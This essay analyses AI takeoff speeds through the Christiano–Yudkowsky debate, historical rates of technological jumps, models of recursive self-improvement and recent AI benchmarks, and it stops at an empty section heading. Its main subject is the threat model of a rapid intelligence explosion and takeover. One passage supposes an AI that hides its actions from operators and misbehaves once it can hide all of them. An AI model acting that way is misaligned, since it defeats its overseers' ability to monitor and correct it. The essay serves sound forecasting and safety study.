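Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether the historical rate of jumps applies to AI in September 2021, in a written discussion that other researchers later joined. Their disagreement matters because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, a gradual takeoff would give people time to test AIs slightly below the human level and to bring in governments, while a sudden one would come with little warning.

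Christiano held that progress is smooth wherever many people are already competing to improve something. He was not surprised when research produced something worth about as much as it cost, or even ten times as much in a case picked for its success, but a much larger return did surprise him. Cheap improvements remain to be found in neglected areas, and people don't neglect areas where a lot of money is at stake.

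The board game Go was an obvious test, because DeepMind's program AlphaGo broke the earlier trend. Christiano replied that individual programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory took an interest, and he estimated the jump at only a few years of progress. He expected the industry to be too large for a jump like that by the time of AGI. He guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach trillions.

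Yudkowsky did not dispute that crowded industries improve smoothly, but he doubted that the decisive steps happen inside them. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of the effort going into transport, and the first atomic pile for a tiny part of military research. Many companies were spending billions on better software when a team of about fifteen people built AlphaGo, but nobody else with similar resources was trying to build the same thing. He argued that even if AI research is a huge industry, the first AGI could come from a neglected corner of it.

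Christiano's rule is difficult to apply because its forecast depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. In 2015, software was a crowded field, but few Go programs had a large laboratory behind them. Someone who draws the boundary after the event can make the field of almost any breakthrough look neglected, or almost any industry look competitive.

The two also disagreed about partial success. Yudkowsky denied that a system with 95% of the necessary technology would have close to 95% of the effect. He knew of no currency that, a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but those were not machines that flew 80% slower. In one of his AI examples, an AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has reason to behave, while one that can hide all of them may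 misbehave. A small gain in ability could therefore produce a large change in behaviour.

Christiano answered that the first aeroplane hardly mattered. Aircraft had to become much better before they were important, and by then aviation was an industry. He argued that few people had worked on flight beforehand because they could expect so little money from the first version. This explanation fits the history of flight well but nuclear weapons poorly.

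He later guessed that, for algorithmic problems people care about, around 10% of progress comes from big jumps and 90% from relatively smooth improvement. AI Impacts' average of 14% is close to that, although it comes from different subjects and counts only jumps of a century or more. Yudkowsky's position requires only a jump at the step that matters most, and neither figure rules that out.

### Whether AI belongs in the class

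Yudkowsky and Christiano's underlying disagreement was about whether the history of technology is the right place to look. Yudkowsky grouped AGI with natural selection and human intelligence and said he made little use of base rates. Christiano asked why *Homo erectus* and present-day AI were missing from that group, since he saw only differences of degree between them and the others.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that knowledge about a specific technology can be better evidence than the historical rate of jumps. Most shops sell no books, but a customer in a bookshop doesn't worry that it may have none. Similarly, he thought, someone who knows that a project amounts to inventing a new kind of human should stop thinking about steam engines and telescopes. He also imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that new physics will one day allow a bomb that could destroy a city. To estimate how much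 more such a bomb might destroy, they would do better to use even very uncertain physics than the history of ships and buildings.

Shah partly agreed. He would start at around 5% and change his estimate if he learned something specific, such as that a technology relied on "entirely new physics". But he saw no equivalent reason in AI, because he did not think the human brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network, so he would stay close to 5%. Similarly, he would doubt that a stranger keeps a fake skeleton at home until he learned that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

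Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had a related worry. If it is enough to say that the facts about intelligence might allow a huge jump, he couldn't see how to avoid giving the same benefit of the doubt to countless start-ups that promise to revolutionise their industries. Most of those start-ups fail to do so. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, added that history can be informative even if AI has nothing physically in common with older inventions, because it also shows how often people have great insights and how prone they are to overrate what is new.

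Shah's approach seems better for someone without a detailed theory of intelligence. Bensinger's alien example works because physics eventually let people calculate the energy in a uranium atom. Nobody can yet calculate how much more capable a mind becomes when its design changes slightly, so a forecaster who discards the historical record has little to replace it with. But the record provides only a starting estimate, which could reasonably be anywhere between 1% and 14%.

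Nate Soares, also of MIRI, suggested that the real disagreement was about AI itself. If researchers already have the basic ideas they need, AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight has already happened. Soares suggested it was AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012. Later progress would then resemble the long development from early aeroplanes to airliners. If a large idea is still missing, the first flight is yet to come, and the steady improvement since 2012 is weak evidence of what will follow it.

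Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet that would test their disagreement. One candidate was the income from Codex, OpenAI's program for writing code. Christiano roughly expected it to start below $10 million a year and double every year after that. Yudkowsky was tempted to bet on any other outcome, but said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would greatly surprise him. He also expected regulation to keep AI from having much effect on economic output before the end of the world, so ordinary economic data could not easily count against his view. Christiano complained that a view that allows so many outcomes in advance shouldn't get credit afterwards for each surprise. He did make one general forecast, that progress in machine learning would become less jumpy as the field grew.

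## Whether self-improvement has a historical precedent

The inventions in AI Impacts' search span more than four thousand years, and people with much the same brains produced all of them. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2013 that such a record might not apply to AI, because an AI could improve the mind that does the inventing and no earlier technology could.

### Inventors who stayed the same

Yudkowsky observed that human brains stayed essentially constant through all the technological progress in known history. Humans may have kept evolving over the past ten thousand years, but not enough to change the brain's basic design, which is about 1,250 cubic centimetres of tissue wired into the same few regions. Building a better aircraft did not make its designers think faster. An AI could rewrite its own code or design a successor, and the improved system could then make the next improvement.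 The historical curves therefore show how fast technology advances when its inventors stay the same, and set no upper limit on how fast it advances when the inventors improve too.

Even if the old limit doesn't apply to AI, AI might never exceed it, because each round of self-improvement might yield smaller gains than the last.

The claim about constant brains is also less clearly true of societies than of individuals. Grace's 2022 *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from AI Impacts, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, who has ordinary abilities but lives in the modern United States. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day, while Bob can buy drinks from other continents. Bob's advantage comes from accumulated and shared discoveries, and from better ways of working together, such as banking and the internet. If human problem-solving ability comes mostly from these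 sources, people have been using that ability to improve it for thousands of years. Self-improving AI would then be a new part of an old feedback loop, though a big one, because none of those inventions changed the speed or design of the brains that used them.

### Faster engineers

Yudkowsky's main example is Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors in a given area of chip doubles about every eighteen months. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended a version of this trend until a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would keep the same pace once such minds existed. Kurzweil, answering on the spot, said it would keep going because of superintelligent machines.

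Yudkowsky thought the pace of progress in computing should depend on how fast the engineers think, not on calendar time. If researchers ran on the computers they design and needed eighteen months of their own time to double computing speed, the first doubling would take eighteen calendar months. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half. The total would never exceed 36 months, however many doublings there were.

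Yudkowsky also gives a continuous version, in which every small gain in speed helps at once. If s is computing speed relative to the start and t is the time in months, the equation is

ds/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × s²

One factor of s is there because speed grows in proportion to itself, and the other because the researchers experience s months for every calendar month. The solution is

s = 1 / (1 − t × ln 2 / 18)

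which becomes infinite after 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months.

Yudkowsky did not treat such figures as forecasts, because real growth would run into physical limits and chip-making also needs tools and sensors that can keep up. He took a lower bound from the example, that chips should improve faster with faster researchers than they do now. As an extreme case, he reasoned that a mind could in principle think a million times as fast as a human, since nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. It would live through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. He found it hard to believe that such a mind would still need eighteen months to produce the next chip.

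A sceptic could reply that chips might become harder to improve just as AI starts working on them. Yudkowsky called that an unsupported coincidence. He also suggested that any regular curve of rising difficulty that prevented an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could not have achieved exponential progress. That claim is too strong, because human effort was also growing exponentially, and fast enough growth in effort can produce exponential progress even when returns are too low for self-improvement to take off. Yudkowsky's better evidence is that the power of Intel's chips doubled faster than the company's investment in developing them, which suggests that returns on chip research were high.

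### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Yudkowsky described the wider dispute as a conflict between two lessons from the social sciences. The first, the "outside view", comes from psychology. People tend to be far too optimistic about when they will finish their Christmas shopping, and their estimates get worse if they picture the details. They estimate better if they recall when they finished last year. Taking an outside view of a new technology means setting aside its special features and looking at how similar technologies turned out. AI Impacts used its base rate of jumps in this way.

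The Lucas critique, from economics, explains how a well-observed pattern can mislead. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a relationship called the Phillips curve, so governments seemed able to accept higher inflation in exchange for lower unemployment. But the data came from a time when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When it abandoned that goal to push unemployment even lower, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. In the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together.

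In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern can hold under one policy but fail when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour. He said that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model what stays the same under both the old and new policies, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

Yudkowsky compares constant human brains to the old policy. A rate of progress per year is a surface pattern that depends on who does the research, so it may not hold once AI does the research. This problem could affect AI Impacts' measure, which expresses every jump in years of earlier progress. Yudkowsky wanted to measure something deeper, such as how much improvement a given amount of thinking yields, because that might stay the same when the minds change.

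The Lucas critique can't be used to predict the direction in which a pattern will break. The Phillips curve shifted for the worse, and AI progress could slow down under a new regime if, for example, AI systems were poor at finding new ideas. Yudkowsky bases his expectation of faster progress on his argument about engineers, not on the Lucas critique.

Robin Hanson, the main defender of the outside view in this debate, warned that it is far too easy to invent new mechanisms and abstractions. He wanted people to test them on familiar subjects before applying them to distant ones. He also expected people to make excuses for treating the next great economic transition as an exception, as they had once done for internet companies. The warning is fair, since nobody had measured the "difficulty" and "knowledge" in Yudkowsky's account of chips, but it doesn't make a trend reliable after its cause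 has changed.

Yudkowsky also objected to using base rates. Chess programs, chips and scientific papers have all improved along different curves, but most of these curves were fairly regular because each reflects how that particular process works. AI's curve won't be a random draw from past curves, so the share of them with a given shape doesn't give the chance that AI's curve will have that shape.

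A defender of base rates can answer that the barrel represents the forecaster's ignorance. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient starts from how common a disease is, even though every case of the disease has a definite cause. The doctor should revise that estimate after learning something relevant about the patient. For Yudkowsky, the relevant fact about AI is its ability to improve itself.

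### Common loops that rarely take over

AI Impacts replied in 2018 that this fact was not enough, because feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate events. Grace argued similarly in her 2022 essay that technology already helps to improve technology, so people need evidence that a loop is fast before they conclude that it will be explosive. If AI's loop is ordinary, AI systems would speed up AI research about as much as earlier technologies sped up their own improvement.

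A feedback loop alone doesn't make growth accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains why with a system that reinvests a tenth of its output. With 200 units of input, it produces 20 units of output and reinvests 2, so its input grows by 1%. With 400 units of input, it produces 40 and reinvests 4, so its input still grows by 1%. Growth speeds up only if doubling the input more than doubles the output. If 400 units of input produce 80 of output, the growth rate rises to 2%, and if 800 then produce 320, it rises to 4%.

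AI Impacts did not base its claim that feedback loops "very rarely" dominate on a count. Its page on the argument lists no loops, and it did not look for them in its search for jumps, which it filed under progress "without feedback". A count would need rules for what is a feedback loop and when one dominates events. Every business that reinvests its profits is a feedback loop, so a loose enough definition could make the share of loops that dominate arbitrarily low.

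Yudkowsky raised a related problem in his first reply to Grace, which *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reproduces. He found it hard to tell which of her arguments used past rates of progress as evidence about inputs and returns, and which put AI in a reference class to "demand big proof burdens" of the other side. The argument about feedback loops seems to be the second kind, because it requires a strong reason to treat AI's loop as exceptional but includes no information about the returns from ordinary loops.

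*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of how much faster a fixed number of researchers make new discoveries when the existing technology is 1% better. If discoveries speed up by more than 1%, the technology can keep accelerating without more researchers. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the estimates are well below 1%, so steady progress has required more and more research.

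This supports AI Impacts' view of past loops, but it leaves out the loop that AI would add. In those estimates, better technology makes discoveries easier for the same human researchers. An AI that does research also adds to the research effort as it improves. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the effects add together:

effect of better algorithms on human discovery + effect through more capable AI > 1

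When this condition holds, algorithmic progress accelerates without further outside help. If the first effect were 0.5, for example, the second would only need to exceed 0.5. The industrial estimates are evidence about the first effect but not the second.

The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* lists feedback loops that stayed within limits. Smartphone sales and capabilities grew explosively until about 2015, when the market became saturated. An invasive species spreads until it has covered the available territory. Evolution improves its own machinery, such as mutation rates and the way animals choose mates, without running out of control. The essay adds that no such process in Earth's history has escaped all limits, since the planet still exists in its current form, though AI could be the first.

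Earth's survival is weak evidence that feedback loops meet limits, because nobody would be here to write about a loop that had destroyed the planet. The other examples show that loops meet limits, but a limit can come very late. For example, an invasive species that spreads until it has covered an island may have driven out everything else by then.

AI Impacts asked for a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or for a quantitative model that implies one. The argument from constant brains gives a reason to think AI's loop is unusual, but not that it will be fast or persistent. Economists have since built quantitative models and begun to estimate their parameters.

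### More people, more ideas

People who disagree about whether self-improvement has a precedent may be using the term differently. METR (2026) notes that some writers apply "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI's abilities to its improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves with no human help. Almost every technology is a precedent in the loosest sense and none is in the strictest, so it is more useful to ask which parts of the feedback loop each case shares with AI self-improvement.

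The best-known candidate is the growth of the human population, which the economist Michael Kremer modelled as a loop. More people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming feed more people. Forethought gives these approximate figures:

| Year | Population | Years to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 1,100 |
| 1100 | 400 million | 660 |
| 1760 | 800 million | 140 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 60 |
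| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 40 |
| 2000 | 6.4 billion | |

Each doubling of the human population took less time than the one before. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, but the acceleration is far too large to come from errors in them.

This case is evidence against both sides. AI Impacts' staff said that feedback loops very rarely dominate. That allows for exceptions, but this one shaped most of human history. It also means AI would not be the first thing to accelerate by adding inventors. The earlier acceleration came from having more inventors and didn't require cleverer ones. AI could add inventors much more quickly, since a new person takes about twenty years to become a useful researcher and copying a program takes far less time.

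The acceleration has also stopped. The world has a little over 8 billion people, about a third of the way to doubling since 2000. As people became richer, they chose to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to proportionally more people. This weakened the feedback loop between population and output well before the planet ran out of food. Forethought argues that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-shaped curve, because returns eventually fall. AI systems don't choose how many copies to make the way parents choose how many children to have, but their feedback loop could weaken for other reasons, such as a chip shortage.

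### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson proposed a longer series of precedents in a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes. He described history as long periods of steady growth, separated by rare transitions to a much faster rate. He counted perhaps four transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He inferred from these that another might be due within a century. It would take a few years at most, and the world economy would then double every week to every month, instead of about every fifteen years as it does now.

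Four transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and the earliest concern the growth of brains or populations more than anything like an economy. But they offer some evidence about what happened when inventors changed, because the first two were changes in brains, whereas farming and industry arrived without any great change in the human brain. Yudkowsky also used human intelligence as a comparison, calculating that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. A programmer, by contrast, can design a complicated new mechanism in a day. The rise of humans therefore shows that a new kind of designer can work vastly faster than the old one. It doesn't show what happens when a designer redesigns itself, because evolution produced the human brain and humans have not yet been able to rebuild it.

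Hanson expected the next transition to come from "ems", software copies of human brains. The owners of ems could turn computer hardware into skilled workers almost at once, so the economy could grow as fast as people could build computers. Yudkowsky thought this left out the more important possibilities of faster, larger and better-designed brains. He cited the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month, meaning that extra workers are often a poor substitute for extra working time.

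Hanson also doubted that a single project could pull ahead of everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes his description of the "local" explosion he considers unlikely, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big improvement in its AI's design. His growth modes aren't a precedent for this, because they describe whole populations and economies.

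Hanson wrote that the next transition would change the growth rate rather than change capabilities directly. A search for jumps can easily miss such a change. The most recent transition, the Industrial Revolution, barely shows on a graph of British economic output, which Astral Codex Ten presents as a smooth exponential curve.

### Computers that help design computers

The closest technological precedent is the computer. By 2013 the largest Core i7 processor had more than two billion transistors, and Yudkowsky said that human engineers could no longer design such chips without computers. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* counts this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because chips haven't improved at an uncontrolled rate even though better chips run the design software faster.

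Using computers to design better computers is an incomplete loop, because engineers still do part of the work. Suppose designing a chip takes six months of engineers' thinking and then six months of computing. If each new chip is twice as fast as the last, the computing takes three months for the next design and a month and a half for the one after. The total falls from twelve months to nine and then to seven and a half, but it can never fall below the six months the engineers need.

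Cunningham and colleagues describe the same effect within AI research. They suppose that training an AI requires two algorithms and that AI can improve only one of them. Improving that one may cause a "growth spurt", but the spurt stalls as the other algorithm comes to make up nearly all the cost of training. They think such spurts are likely because AI will probably be better at some parts of the research than others.

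The slow history of computer-aided design is therefore good evidence about AI that helps human researchers but poor evidence about AI that replaces them. The same history gives some support to the idea that fully automated research would lead to an explosion. Forethought reports an estimate that chip technology has recently doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative research inputs, which gives an r of about 5. It expects r to fall as easy discoveries run out but to stay well above 1, the level above which progress would accelerate if AI did all the research.

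An r of 5 is consistent with the finding that chips do not accelerate by themselves. In the simplest version of the economists' model, the effect of existing technology on new discoveries is 1 − 1/r, or 0.8. That is below 1, so a fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress. If chips did all the research and their output rose in proportion to their speed, the effect would increase by 1 to 1.8, and progress would accelerate. This is an idealised case, since chip research also needs factories and experiments.

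### A loop without jumps

A feedback loop can produce an explosion without producing a jump. The following example is constructed, not taken from data. Suppose a measure of AI capability takes 12 months to double for the first time, and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. An AI that did all its own research on a fixed stock of computers would speed up at about this rate if r were 2. The time needed for n doublings is

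t = 40 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) months

so every doubling, however many there are, happens before month 40.

The table applies AI Impacts' method to this curve, with one record per doubling and an exponential trend from the start.

| Doubling | Time taken (months) | Finished in month | Size of jump (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | no earlier trend |
| 2 | 8.4 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 26.3 | 4.3 |
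| 4 | 4.1 | 30.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 33.3 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 35.3 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 36.7 | 4.5 |

The first four doublings take 30.4 months, an average of 7.6 months each. The fifth takes 2.9 months, so it is 4.7 months ahead of the trend. No later doubling is further ahead, so no step on this curve is even one year ahead, and a substantial jump has to be at least ten years ahead.

Less frequent records make the steps larger. With one record a year, the measure has doubled about 2.6 times by month 24 and 6.5 times by month 36. It averaged 1.3 doublings a year over the first two years, so the 3.9 doublings in the third year represent about three years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the year they took leaves a jump of about two years, even though the measure has risen roughly ninetyfold since the start. To find a ten-year jump, an observer who took a reading in month 36 would have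 to take the next one within about an hour of month 40.

No real process would follow this curve to the end. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such growth would probably end when developers can no longer shorten the time between AI generations. If no doubling can take less than a month, the measure settles into monthly doublings just before month 37, and by month 48 it has doubled about 18 times, a rise of roughly 300,000-fold. The yearly record for month 48 is still less than five years ahead of the trend.

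AI Impacts' method has the opposite problem with slow loops. If Forethought's population figures were the only records, the method would find a jump of 440 years in 1760 and one of 740 years in 1900, although the population didn't change abruptly in either year. Both curves accelerate steadily, but the population took centuries to double, while the constructed measure takes months. A search that measures jumps in years can therefore report a slow loop as a series of large jumps and miss a fast one.

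*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes Nate Soares as saying that nobody claims the game-playing program AlphaZero had massive discontinuities in its learning curve. He said its curve was much steeper than its predecessor's because its developers had rebuilt the design. He expected that a new system might sometimes pass everything humans know in an afternoon, and he thought the main disagreement was whether early progress would come from systems like that or from existing ones that keep improving.

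The rarity of past jumps doesn't help us tell whether AI will follow a curve like the constructed one or one where each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress fizzles. A search would find no jumps on either curve. Grace accepted in 2018 that a small group or an AI could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she thought it less likely.

Because jumps are rare, people are more likely to see such a curve coming, as Grace argued. In the example, anyone who timed the intervals would know by month 27 that the first three had lasted 12, 8.4 and 5.9 months, and would have about a year left to act. Someone who waited for a jump would get no warning.

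## What measurements of AI itself add

AI Impacts included two measures of AI among its 38 trends, one for chess and one for image recognition. Broader measures have appeared since then, and starting in 2025 researchers also tried to estimate the strength of the feedback loop directly.

### Chess and AlexNet

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware and gives each an Elo rating, a score based on its results. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* followed the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 and found that it rose in a roughly straight line. The ratings show nothing unusual around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match the press treated as a turning point. The only departure from the trend that AI Impacts staff thought worth mentioning was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress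 at the previous rate.

Katja Grace had already examined that jump in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time as the association moved some programs to faster computers. Rating lists that kept their old hardware also recorded a large jump, though a smaller one, so she concluded that the new program and the faster hardware had both contributed. Part of the four years therefore came from the change in test hardware.

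The image recognition record is much shorter. It begins in 2010 with ImageNet, a competition in which programs label photographs. The best error rate was 28.2% that year and 25.8% the next, and AlexNet reduced it to 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that this was a jump of three years if progress is measured by the error rate, four years by its logarithm, and six years by its reciprocal. AI Impacts called the shape of the trend "entirely ambiguous" because there were only two years of earlier results.

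AlexNet could hardly have scored much higher on the first of these scales. The error rate had been falling by 2.4 points a year, so even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have been just under ten years ahead, short of AI Impacts' threshold. Nate Soares suggested that AlexNet was AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight. If so, the most important step in the field so far falls well below that threshold.

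### Epoch's index

A single benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) rarely stays difficult long enough to show a good trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems master most benchmarks soon after they appear. Researchers then write harder ones, but they can't compare the new scores with the old scores.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 130.0 in June 2024. By 12 September 2024 it had reached 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

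The index had gained 4.2 points in about fifteen months, or 3.3 points a year. It then gained 6.6 points in less than three months over the summer of 2024. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken two years, so the jump put the index about 1.8 years ahead of its previous trend.

That figure depends on o1-mini's score and on the past rate of progress, and both are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0 for the score, which puts the jump between 0.7 and 2.2 years if the earlier scores are exactly right. The past rate depends on where the trend starts. Starting with GPT-4, an unusually strong model, makes the next fifteen months look slow. The table shows the jump at three past rates, each of which has some support in Epoch's data.

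| Past rate | Basis | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points a year | The records of March 2023 and June 2024 | 1.8 years |
| 6 points a year | Trend for non-reasoning models | 0.9 years |
| 8 points a year | Average before April 2024 | 0.6 years |

None of these jumps is close to ten years. Even at the slowest rate, a ten-year jump would have taken the index from 130 to about 164. The frontier first passed that level in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 167 in September of that year. To just meet AI Impacts' threshold, a single model would have had to deliver roughly two years' worth of some of the fastest progress on record.

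*General capability*, an essay about how to measure AI, raises the more basic problem that the size of a point on the index depends on its makers' modelling assumptions. It compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The ranking of AI models is fairly secure, but stretching one part of the scale would change the size of a jump measured in years and could make steady progress look like acceleration.

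### Faster growth since 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. It warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Epoch AI also reports that growth in METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024.

A change in growth rate like this can matter more than the jump. At 15 points a year, the index would rise 30 points in two years, compared with 16 at the old rate. The 14-point difference equals nearly two years of progress at the old rate, and it could build up even if each new model were only slightly better than the last.

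In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four AI metrics and tested how well each predicted held-back scores. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of the other models.

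AI Impacts had seen the same combination in older technologies. A forecaster who knew this in September 2024 would have had some reason to take o1-mini as a sign that progress would speed up. But the acceleration is poor evidence of an intelligence explosion, because it coincided with a new training method that human researchers developed. A better method can raise the growth rate once without AI speeding up AI research.

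Growth can also appear to accelerate when data from companies growing at different rates are combined. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, the combined growth rate rises towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up.

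In 2026 some observers thought they saw another jump. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates the gain on the index at more than eight months of progress, which would put the model at least six months ahead of trend. The essay converts the gain into METR's measure and gets tasks of 87 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6. METR's own estimate was only "at least 16 hours", because its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

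### A benchmark without a past

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks far more abrupt. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, in March 2026. By the foundation's figures, the best AI system scored 0.5% at the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

AI Impacts' method can't measure the rise from 0.5% to 30.2%, because it needs at least two earlier records and there was only one. The foundation could have tested older models too, but they would presumably have scored close to zero, and almost any rise from a flat trend looks like centuries of progress at the earlier rate.

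By September there were two earlier records, so it's possible to calculate a jump. The score had risen by about 7.4 points a month between March and July. At that rate, the 32.5 points Astra added in about six weeks would have taken 4.4 months, so Astra was three months ahead of a linear trend. On an exponential curve through the same two records, the score had been doubling about every three weeks. Astra only doubled it once in six weeks, so it was about three weeks behind that curve. Two earlier records are too few to establish whether the September result was early or late.

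It also could never be ten years early, because ten years of progress at 7.4 points a month is nearly 900 points, and the test has a maximum of 100.

The scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison between companies. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a setup that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's memory of the puzzle. Changing the setup added 37 points, more than the whole gain since July.

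Within six months, AI systems went from failing almost all of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles to solving most of them. But scores on one new test can rise rapidly while general ability improves smoothly, because a test doesn't show any progress until systems are good enough to pass part of it. The Atlantic speed record jumped in a similar way once aircraft were able to make the crossing.

### Why progress accelerates if r is above one

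How much AI gains by working on itself depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Past technological jumps, large or small, don't show how big that gain is.

Let R be the total research effort so far and A the efficiency of AI software, with both set to 1 at the start. The definition of r then means that

A = R^r

because doubling R multiplies A by 2 to the power r. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The effort they add each month is therefore proportional to A:

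dR/dt = c × A = c × R^r

where c is a constant. Dividing by R gives the growth rate of total effort:

growth rate = c × R^(r − 1)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as research accumulates. With r equal to 1 the exponent is zero and growth is steadily exponential, and with r below 1 growth slows down. The growth rate of A is always r times that of R, so software speeds up or slows down in the same way. It follows that each doubling of efficiency takes

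2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

The next table uses this formula to show how long ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) would take for a hypothetical AI whose first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long as the last | about 9,000 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | about 500 years |
| 1 | just as long | 5 years |
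| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | about 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 15 months |

Modest differences in r separate the fizzle from the explosion that Yudkowsky described. At an r of 0.5, the thousandfold gain takes longer than the history of modern science, and at an r of 2 it takes less than two years. The calculation assumes that r stays constant, which is unlikely.

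### Estimates of r

Grace's 2013 report was an early attempt to collect data on software progress. Besides chess, it covered areas such as factoring large numbers and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had brought gains roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware, and that the improvement was mostly smooth on a scale of years. These figures measure the output of research but not how much research it took, so they can't be used to estimate r.

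Later work added estimates of effort. Forethought cites Epoch's figures for r, which are about 1.4 for ImageNet training efficiency, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for finding the best allocation of resources) and 3.5 for a class of problem solvers.

AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in either chess or ImageNet, yet the estimates of r are below 1 for chess and above 1 for ImageNet. These estimates suggest that if the programs had been doing their own research, progress would have slowed down in chess and accelerated in image recognition.

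None of these estimates measures exactly what an intelligence explosion requires. Forethought notes that efficiency is only part of progress, because researchers also make AI do things it couldn't do before, however much anyone spent. Counting these new capabilities raises r considerably. But AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If the number of these AI researchers doubles but the number of computers doesn't, each one can test fewer ideas, which lowers the return.

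After adjusting for both effects, Davidson and Houlden estimated an r of 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range covers the whole table above, from 9,000 years to 15 months. Eth and Davidson gave a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for the shortage of computing power. Forethought concluded that software alone had about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress.

Forethought's estimates are higher when AI improves hardware too. In this model the loops' r values add up, so a software loop with an r of 0.8 and a chip design loop with an r of 3 would together have an r of 3.8. It put the chance of acceleration at about 75% if AI improves both software and chip design, and at about 90% if robots also build the chips. All three figures exclude the effects of regulation and any other human decision to slow down. Hardware loops also take longer to complete because the chips have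 to be manufactured, so a high r there doesn't mean early progress would be fast.

The estimates use data from human researchers, so they have to assume that AI researchers would face similar returns. This assumption was unavoidable in early 2025, but by 2026 AI systems were doing enough research for people to start measuring their contribution.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

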